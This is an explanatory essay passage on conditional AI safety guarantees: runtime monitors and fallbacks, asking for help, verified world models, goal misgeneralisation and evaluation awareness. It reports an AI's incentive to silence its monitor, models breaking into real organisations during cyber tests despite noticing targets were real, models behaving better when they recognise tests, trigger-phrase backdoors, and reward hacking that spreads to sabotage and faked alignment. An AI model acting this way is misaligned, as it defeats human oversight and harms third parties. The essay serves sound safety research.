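If designers can't make an AI behave safely when the condition is false, they can add a monitor that checks for signs that the condition has failed. The AI works normally until the monitor detects such signs. The system then stops the AI, asks a person or hands control to a simpler system with its own guarantee. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

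*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical self-driving car with a main driving system and a backup. The designers model the scenarios in which the main system drives, including the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Monitors check whether the assumptions in those models still hold, and the backup takes over if they don't or soon won't. The backup has to satisfy fewer safety rules, but it assumes less about the car's surroundings.

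Monitoring suits systems that do their useful work while C is true, so it doesn't suit Alice. For Alice, C is that Bob is off, which is false about 99% of the time. If a monitor caught 90% of those cases, Alice would hand over to the fallback about 89% of the time, and the asteroid would usually hit.

### What a monitor does to the bound

In the example from the first section, C holds 95% of the time and the system fails 0.1% of the time under C, so the guarantee allows harm in up to 5.1% of cases. We can add a monitor that catches 90% of failures of C and raises false alarms in 2% of cases where C holds. After any alarm, a fallback that fails 1% of the time takes over.

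| Case | Share of all cases | Failure rate | Contribution to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C true, no alarm | 93.1% | 0.1% | 0.093% |
| C true, false alarm | 1.9% | 1% | 0.019% |
| C false, alarm | 4.5% | 1% | 0.045% |
| C false, no alarm | 0.5% | Up to 100% | 0.5% |

The total is about 0.66%, and missed failures of C account for 0.5 percentage points of it. Making the main system ten times safer under C would lower the total only to 0.57%, and a perfect fallback would lower it to 0.59%. A monitor that caught 99% of failures, with the same rate of false alarms, would lower it to 0.21%.

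The calculation assumes that failure rates don't depend on the alarm. In particular, the fallback has to be as safe when C is false as when C is true. If engineers measured its 1% failure rate only when C was true, the rate when C is false could be much higher. If it is 10%, the bound rises to 1.06%. If the fallback always fails when C is false, the bound returns to 5.1%, the same as without the monitor.

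The staff might also start ignoring alarms if most of them are false. About 30% of alarms are false in this example, but if C failed in only 0.1% of cases, about 96% would be.

### Seeing the failure in time

A monitor has to detect the failure early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its sensors detect fog 100 metres ahead, five seconds away. If slowing to a safe speed takes four seconds, the monitor has one second to raise the alarm. A person who needs ten seconds to take over would take control 100 metres inside the fog.

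Some conditions fail too gradually for an alarm like this. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The result suggests a low failure rate, but only while other people drive as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and a monitor that checks only for fog or broken sensors would miss that change.

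### Keeping the AI from silencing the alarm

The AI also mustn't benefit from influencing the monitor. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its task and 2 if the fallback takes over. Each alarm then lowers its score by 8 points, so it has a reason to stop the monitor from raising alarms.

The problem is worse for an AI whose utility is constant when C is false. In the worlds that count for this AI, C is true, so every alarm is a false alarm. With false alarms in 2% of covered cases, the monitor loses it an average of 0.16 points there:

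0.02 × (10 − 2) = 0.16

It gains nothing from the correct alarms, because it is indifferent to what happens outside C. It would therefore disable the monitor whenever doing so used up less than 0.16 points, even if it knew that C was probably false.

Designers could compensate the AI for the points it loses, as in Armstrong's indifference methods. But the AI would then have no incentive to keep the monitor working, just as an AI could delete its shutdown function without losing any points. It is safer to put the monitor where the AI can't reach it, or to build an AI whose goals include keeping the alarm accurate.

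### Asking for help

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the computer scientist Benjamin Plaut considers the condition that an AI's situation resembles those it encountered in training. He argues that this condition will inevitably fail sometimes for an AI deployed in the real world, so the AI should recognise when this happens and ask for help.

Plaut's example is a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then, in use, finds a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot can't work out which by reasoning about that training, but a person could tell it. People can't watch every robot all the time, but one person might be able to supervise many robots that ask only when they need to. While it waits for an answer, the robot should do nothing or follow a cautious fallback.

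One objection is that a misaligned AI wouldn't ask for help. Plaut accepts that such an AI would probably misreport its uncertainty, but says the proposal is meant to be part of training, not to catch misaligned systems after deployment. The training would produce an AI that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask about it. That answer is fair, but it means the safety of asking for help depends on whether the training succeeds.

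### What asking for help can guarantee

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything and seeing what goes well. This is no use if one mistake can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor instead. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows it the action the mentor would take. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. Multiplying the payoffs over T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

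regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The goal is for the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both to approach zero as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that this is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible inputs into sections, where knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks its mentor for help 100 times. It learns the right action in at most 100 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and gets about half of them wrong. With the simplest settings of their construction, each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing catastrophe. After 450,000 wrong actions, catastrophe is almost certain, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

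The positive result requires that the mentor's policy isn't too complicated. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that they can't be too heavily concentrated on a few possibilities.

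Both their negative and positive results assume "local generalisation". If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. This means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. For example, advice about a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3-millimetre spot. If the danger jumped abruptly at 3 millimetres, the measure of distance would have to treat those two spots as very different.

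Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the goal. It assigns a weight to each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen a different action, so it makes few mistakes. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input, and queries the mentor if not. This check limits the harm from each remaining mistake, because the agent makes mistakes only near situations where the mentor has already shown that the action is safe.

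The theorem shows that the agent can eventually become safe and self-sufficient, but this may take impractically long. If n is the number of dimensions that describe an input, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10% after a million steps if n is 1. If n is 10, it is still 72% after a million steps and takes 10⁴² steps to reach 10%. A real agent might do better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

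*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds where an action can permanently cut off some possibilities. Without help, such an agent may face two untried actions and have no way to tell which leads to high reward forever and which leads to none. With a mentor and similar assumptions, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though nobody resets it to its starting point.

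Both results judge the agent relative to its mentor, so an agent that follows a reckless mentor can have no regret and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

These algorithms also need an exact measure of how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. His agenda describes a test of practical detectors in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

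Plaut and his collaborators gave the agent the option of handing the rest of the level to an expert. They tested several ways of deciding when to hand over, using a random decision at the start of each level as a baseline. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than the random baseline. Plaut suggests that these methods were built to detect larger changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

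Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that had played for a long time without finding the coin was likely to get help. But this worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If it killed the player, help would often come too late.

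Language models give a more useful signal, at least on simple questions. Plaut's group tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and looked at the probability each model gave its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, so answers given a probability of 90% weren't right 90% of the time, but the probabilities still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. That may be enough for a monitor. If a model gave every correct answer a probability of 90% and every wrong one 80%, its probabilities would be misleading, but an alarm that went off below 85% would catch every error.

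The group also tested whether models that use software tools would stop when a task looked risky. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. A prompt telling the models when they must quit raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the group didn't test a safety prompt that left out quitting, so the prompt may have worked by making the models think about safety.

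### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger assurance than tests like these can provide. They define a "guaranteed safe" AI as having three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

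The proof applies to the world as the model describes it, so C is the condition that the model is accurate in the ways that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly a small doubt can grow. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. They therefore say that people or software should be able to check the model, or the relevant parts of it, while the AI is running.

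Designers can also make C more likely to hold by making the model less specific. The model can include a range of possible pedestrian behaviours instead of a single prediction, and the verifier then has to prove that the car is safe for all of them. A wider range is more likely to include what the pedestrian actually does, but it makes the proof harder to find. If the car must be safe for every conceivable behaviour, it may never move.

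Critics may say that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complex, dangerous plans would itself need a fairly predictable world, so accurate models should be possible. This argument is not enough, because an AI's internal model could be accurate without being something people can read or a verifier can use. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict when a model includes human behaviour. Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A monitor needs explicit assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

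ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because AI companies seemed likely to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme turned to general verification tools, with a formally verified firewall as the leading test case.

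Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that, by May 2026, international agreement on a gatekeeper looked less likely to come in time. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to help AI agents produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also wants tools that check whether new observations fit the mathematical model, as an additional layer of defence.

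A firewall is a sensible place to start because its specification mostly concerns data and connections, which are much easier to model than society. But a proof that a firewall blocks intruders from a water system doesn't limit what an AI does elsewhere. The programme has moved towards protecting the world from AI systems that have no safety guarantee.

### A test environment with an open door

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed a case where the condition failed and no monitor detected it. Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests were meant to run in sealed environments, and the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Some of the machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the environments.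 In three incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise.

The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and found all three incidents by the next day. The false assumption had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

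In this case, C was easy to observe. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The review linked six of 141,006 test runs to the incidents. Those six are the runs in which a model broke into a real organisation, so they don't show how often the environments were open to the internet.

Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual misuse safeguards to measure their full abilities, which it considered safe only if the environment was properly contained. Anthropic wrongly assumed that this condition held, so several layers of protection were missing when they were needed. It says the safeguards would have blocked the models' actions. If so, leaving them on would have been an effective fallback, but doing so would also have interfered with the measurement.

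The models could have acted as monitors, since they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised this and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they do show that an AI can notice that C has failed and still not switch to safe behaviour.

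### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping would have been safe in those tests because nothing depended on the models finishing. Elsewhere, stopping can be as dangerous as carrying on, for example with a pump that cools a reactor or a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

Suppose a monitor suspects that a car's sensors have failed. If they have, driving on leads to a crash 20% of the time. If they haven't, driving on is safe. Stopping in the lane leads to a crash 1% of the time either way. With p as the probability that the sensors have failed, stopping is safer when

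0.20 × p > 0.01

so the car should stop only if p is above 5%. If it can pull onto the hard shoulder with a crash risk of 0.01%, it should do so whenever p is above 0.05%. A safer fallback lets designers set the alarm to go off much earlier.

Plaut describes a theorem, proved with Sarah Liaw, about an agent that has no mentor to ask. In each situation, the agent can follow its trained policy or abstain. At first it acts only in fairly familiar situations, then in less familiar ones as it has more time to learn. Its average performance approaches that of the best possible choices if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards don't change abruptly between similar situations. But in the model, abstaining always earns a reward of exactly 0, which means that a harmless fallback always exists. Finding one may be the hardest part of designing the surgical robot.

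A fallback that is safe for one system can also be unsafe when many systems use it at once. Traffic continues if one car pulls over in fog, but 10,000 cars pulling over together may block ambulances. Asking a human for help can fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask one question every ten hours, and each answer takes three minutes. Five people can just keep up. But if a software update makes every robot's surroundings look unfamiliar at the same moment, all 1,000 ask at once, and the last robot waits ten hours for its answer.

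### Who monitors the monitor?

The monitor's 90% detection rate also holds only under a condition. Engineers measured it on the failures they thought to test, so it depends on real failures resembling those, which we can call condition D. If D is false in half the cases where C fails, and the monitor detects nothing in those cases, its overall detection rate falls to 45% and the bound on harm rises from 0.66% to about 2.9%. Plaut makes the same point about using one AI to supervise another, since the supervisor may also fail in unfamiliar situations.

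A second monitor helps if it fails for different reasons. If two monitors each catch 90% of failures independently, together they catch 99%. False alarms almost double if they are also independent, but the bound still falls to about 0.23%. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, the extra false alarms raise the bound slightly, to 0.67%. Two copies of the same neural network, trained on the same data, may be closer to this second case.

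Designers can deal with some monitor failures by running the main system only while the monitor keeps confirming that C holds, rather than running it until the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor crashes or loses power, the confirmations stop and the fallback takes over, so the result is a false alarm rather than a missed failure. This doesn't help if the monitor is running but wrongly confirms that C holds, and it still requires a fallback that is safe to use at any moment.

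The regress can also stop at a condition that people can check directly, such as whether a test machine has a network cable. For a few properties, designers can avoid conditions about the outside world. The strongest kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues consider has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. But without a model, a verifier can check only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that Alice's program never sends an x-coordinate above 90, provided the hardware runs the program correctly. To prove that the laser will never hit a passing satellite, it would need a model of where the satellites are.

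## What do trained models do outside the conditions of their training?

A model made by machine learning also has a condition, but unlike the conditions in the earlier sections, it usually isn't written down. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whenever it does badly on an example. If training goes well, the developers have evidence for a conditional guarantee in which C is "the situation resembles the training examples". Training doesn't include situations outside C, so it doesn't directly shape what the model does in them.

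The same parameters produce the model's behaviour everywhere, though, so training on one example can change what happens on others. Suppose a program has to learn a rule from two examples. When x is 1, y is 1, and when x is 2, y is 2. The rule y = x fits, but so does

y = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any value of k, because the extra term is zero at both examples. At x = 3, the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 3 + 2k, which could be any number. The examples don't favour one rule over another, but a learning method that prefers straight lines will answer 3 every time. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe neural networks in the same way. Several settings of the parameters may do equally well in training and differ elsewhere, and inductive biases and chance effects, such as the random starting values,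 determine which one the developers get.

So behaviour outside C can be entirely predictable and still be wrong.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model gets correct feedback throughout training, then competently pursues a different goal in a new setting. The standard example is CoinRun, the video game in which Plaut's agent ran to the right-hand wall after the researchers moved the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen.

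*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated that agents can keep their skills outside training but pursue the wrong goal. The agents were trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles but often went to the end of the level without getting it. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more often.

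It isn't obvious what goal such an agent has. It might be trying to reach the tall wall at the end of the level rather than to move right, though further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured moving right. They also found that two parts of the agent had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The part that chooses actions went right, while the part that predicts reward responded to a location. For this reason, Shah and colleagues say a model has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents that task.

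Inductive bias can strongly influence which goal a model pursues when the training reward fits more than one. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, and the training data are consistent with both goals.

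Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did worse by pursuing the wrong goal than it would have done with no goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Both failures occurred outside C, but only the first resembles the bad optimisation pressure described earlier.

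In another of their games, the agent itself made C false. It gained reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so training didn't distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it eliminated them permanently.

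Running an agent for longer than it ran in training can also take it outside the conditions of its training. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were worth collecting. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200 steps.

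Language models can fail like this without any reinforcement learning. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was prompted with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns. In each example, the model asked for the two values and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were no unknowns, it asked unnecessary questions, such as "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2.

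These examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it. Real cases can also be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early model trained to be helpful and harmless, gave advice on robbing a grocery shop. It may have misgeneralised by learning to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. In that case, the model learned what they taught it and did not misgeneralise.

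### How many exceptions does training need?

Misplacing the coin in 2% of training levels can nearly fix CoinRun, but a large and varied training set may not contain enough such exceptions by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which there are too few. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the stand-in require different behavior, and suppose that scores in each level run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops short of the best possible score. If it accepts any agent within ε of that score, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept an agent with the wrong goal.

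For example, if the intended goal and the stand-in differ on 1% of levels and training gets within 2% of the best score, the final score can't rule out that the agent learned the stand-in. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and the agent may still have learned the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, with α between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. After standard training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, the threshold was about 1%.

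They then tried choosing training levels to expose the exceptions. The regret in a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels with the highest regret, and the mouse trains on those. Even if only one level in a thousand has cheese outside the corner, the adversary will keep picking it until the mouse learns to look for cheese. In theory, an agent trained this way to within ε of the ideal also scores within ε of the best score on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

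In practice, regret-based training worked at lower values of α than standard training in most cases. In the corner game, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were exceptions. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the exact best score for each, succeeded in all three games at every value of α above zero that the researchers tried. But when the same adversary had to estimate the best score from past attempts, training did worse than the standard method in the game with keys and chests. High scores in the exceptional levels were so rare that the adversary's estimates of the best score, and therefore of the regret, were too low.

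This approach finds situations that training had nearly left out and adds them to the covered case, rather than extending a guarantee in Armstrong's sense. It requires that developers can create those situations and reward the agent correctly in them, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as assumptions. A developer who can simulate cheese anywhere in a maze meets both. In Armstrong's president problem, the designers could easily simulate a president who lives, but they couldn't reward niceness in that simulation because they lacked a definition of it.

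### Extending a concept when its features come apart

In his later work on concept extrapolation, Armstrong tries to do without rewards from cases that training did not cover. In his 2022 interview on AXRP, he used "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a goal stop fitting together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal beyond that point. Splintering comes in degrees. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but it is much less clear what the concept of mass should become when relativity replaces Newton's physics.

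One of Armstrong's examples is an AI that gets rewarded for pictures of smiling people labelled "happy", and not for pictures of frowning people labelled "sad". While the faces and words always agree, the AI has no reason to distinguish them. Then it learns to change the words, which makes pictures of frowning people labelled "happy" possible. At that point, Armstrong wants the AI to notice that faces and words can disagree and produce two possible interpretations of its reward, one about faces and one about text.

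In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the game using a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin at the right. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without getting any reward, and ACE compared what the agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training. This produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

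A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two rewards. For the other agent, the researchers planned to have a person choose the right reward by looking at two pictures, one of a high-scoring moment under each. That agent then trained on its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers tested both agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
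|---|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% | None |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

An agent that has learned nothing about coins still gets 55.5% by bumping into them, so the standard agent's 59% success rate is weak evidence that it was ever looking for the coin. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin.

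The paper's full title claims to solve goal misgeneralisation, which is more than the results support. The best agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Some of those levels may just be hard, but we can't tell how many because the paper doesn't compare the agent with one trained on the true reward in the same levels. With 50,000 levels, the random choice of levels would shift a score by only about 0.2 points, but each agent has only one score, and another training run might have given a different one. The human choice also provides information about the reward, though only one bit, so the prudent agent is the fairer test of extrapolation without help. It gained about 10 points.

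On AXRP, Armstrong called asking a human a stopgap for AIs much less intelligent than people, not a long-term answer. He thought getting the right candidate onto the list was harder than choosing between candidates. Suppose an AI trained on videos of happy people is undecided between making more such videos and making actual people happy. He said most of the problem is solved by then, because the AI can compromise or someone can tell it the answer. He believed an AI with a good model of the world would find "actual happy people" fairly easily, since that fits the videos far better than, say, share prices would, but he said he hadn't proved this.

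He also acknowledged that no theory guarantees success. His mathematical description of splintering was so general that he could easily construct both cases where extrapolation works and cases where it can't. In his view, whether human values extend well is mostly a question for experiments.

### Two classifiers that learn to disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE for images and text. The method needs labelled examples in which two features always agree, and unlabelled examples in which they sometimes don't. It trains two classifiers together, which must both get all the labelled examples right but disagree with each other on some of the unlabelled ones.

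The researchers don't choose which ones. Suppose that, for one unlabelled picture, the first classifier gives "happy" a probability of 60% and the second gives it 30%. The chance that the first says "happy" and the second says "sad" is then

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

ACE calculates this for every unlabelled picture in a batch, then trains the first classifier towards "happy" and the second towards "sad" on the pictures with the highest values. It does the same for the opposite disagreement. Small accidental differences between the classifiers therefore grow. If the faces and words disagree in some of the pictures, one classifier should end up classifying by the faces and the other by the words.

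ACE needs a rough estimate of how many pictures to choose, so the developers set a lower limit on the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled examples where the two features disagree. If they set it at 50% when only 10% of the pictures are mixed, ACE forces the classifiers to disagree about many pictures in which the face and the word match, and at least one classifier must learn something artificial.

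The results fit this account. Across six sets of images or text, ACE with a limit of 10% beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 10%, but got worse as the true rate rose. With a limit of 50%, it was best at true rates of 50% or more and did poorly below that. Two rival methods also depended on the mix rate. One worked best when the features disagreed half the time, and the other when they always disagreed. So ACE also relies on a condition, though a weaker one than the rival methods require. Daniels and colleagues describe ways to estimate the mix rate without labels.

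These scores measure whether the right classifier is among those that ACE produces. The researchers used the true labels to match each classifier to a feature, so a developer would still have to choose between the classifiers.

Producing many hypotheses that disagree isn't enough by itself. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves that even with as many hypotheses as there are unlabelled examples, none is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A hundred pictures can have 2¹⁰⁰ different sets of yes-or-no labels, and almost all of them differ from the first answer, including ones as artificial as grue. When such methods find faces and words, it is because neural networks already tend to pick up features like those. Daniels and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they assume that human concepts fall along natural gaps in the data.

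ACE also needs examples of the uncovered case before that case matters. Its agent explored levels with misplaced coins, and its classifiers trained on mixed pictures. Shah and colleagues point out that some features stay fixed throughout training because they don't vary anywhere in the world at the time. Nobody training a scheduling assistant in 2018 would have had any data, labelled or not, about how people wanted to meet in a pandemic.

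### Models that recognise a test

Large language models pose a particular problem when their good behaviour depends on believing that they are being tested. Developers measure safety in tests, so the results will look good but reveal little about how the models behave in use.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Taken alone, this is a case of good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

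However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the task might be a test, and the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Such a rise can improve a safety score even if the model is no safer in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. Its overall rate of misbehaviour on tests is 9.8% if it recognises 2% of them, but 8.1% if it recognises 20.6%.

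The researchers also changed how much awareness of being tested appeared in the models' reasoning, because a correlation between awareness and good behaviour could arise just from models recognising the easier tests. The models took fewer covert actions when awareness was increased and more when it was reduced. The researchers concluded that awareness might account for part of the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but couldn't say how much.

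Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, changed a model's internal activity instead of its reasoning. They first made the model's behaviour depend on C in a known and harmless way, by training it to write more type hints (optional notes in Python code) when it appeared to be under evaluation. They then added a fixed pattern to the network's activity, which they had derived from the model before this training. The model began to act as if it were deployed, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test.

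Testers could therefore use steering during a test to see how a model behaves in conditions the test doesn't otherwise cover. But the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was and could check that steering revealed it. With an ordinary model, a tester who steers and sees no change can't tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the steering failed to reveal it.

A model that notices a scenario is contrived may take more care without concealing anything, much as a driver who had no plan to speed slows down on seeing a police car. The motive makes little difference to the guarantee, because the good behaviour depends on C either way. It does affect what happens next, because a model that was actively hiding something would probably look for better ways to tell tests from real use.

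Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Breaking into a target was acceptable in the sealed test but harmful outside it. The model's values did not have to change for it to cause harm, because it was wrong about whether condition C held.

### Narrow training with wide effects

The examples so far involve good behaviour that failed, or may have failed, to carry over to new conditions, but bad behaviour sometimes carries over much further than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs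 should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

The network may have learned a general character rather than a coding habit. Text by people who secretly sabotage code probably resembles other text by people with bad intentions, so the easiest way to make insecure code more likely may be to make the whole character more likely. A control experiment supports this explanation. It used the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on them didn't produce the hostile answers, so the apparent intention behind the code must have made the difference.

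*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found further support inside the networks. Certain patterns of activity, including one linked to toxic characters, became stronger in the misaligned models and could be used to predict misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. These results suggest that the models had shifted to a character they could already imitate, which is more reassuring than if they had acquired a new and deeply rooted goal. The shift could still cause harm while it lasts.

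Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Those models gave hostile answers to other questions only when the phrase was present. Here C is "the trigger is absent", and the models behave well only when C holds. They would look safe in any number of tests without the phrase.

Writing insecure code was an artificial task, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in coding tasks that Anthropic used for real training. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get reward without doing the task. Once the model learned to exploit these flaws, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned, and attempt sabotage.

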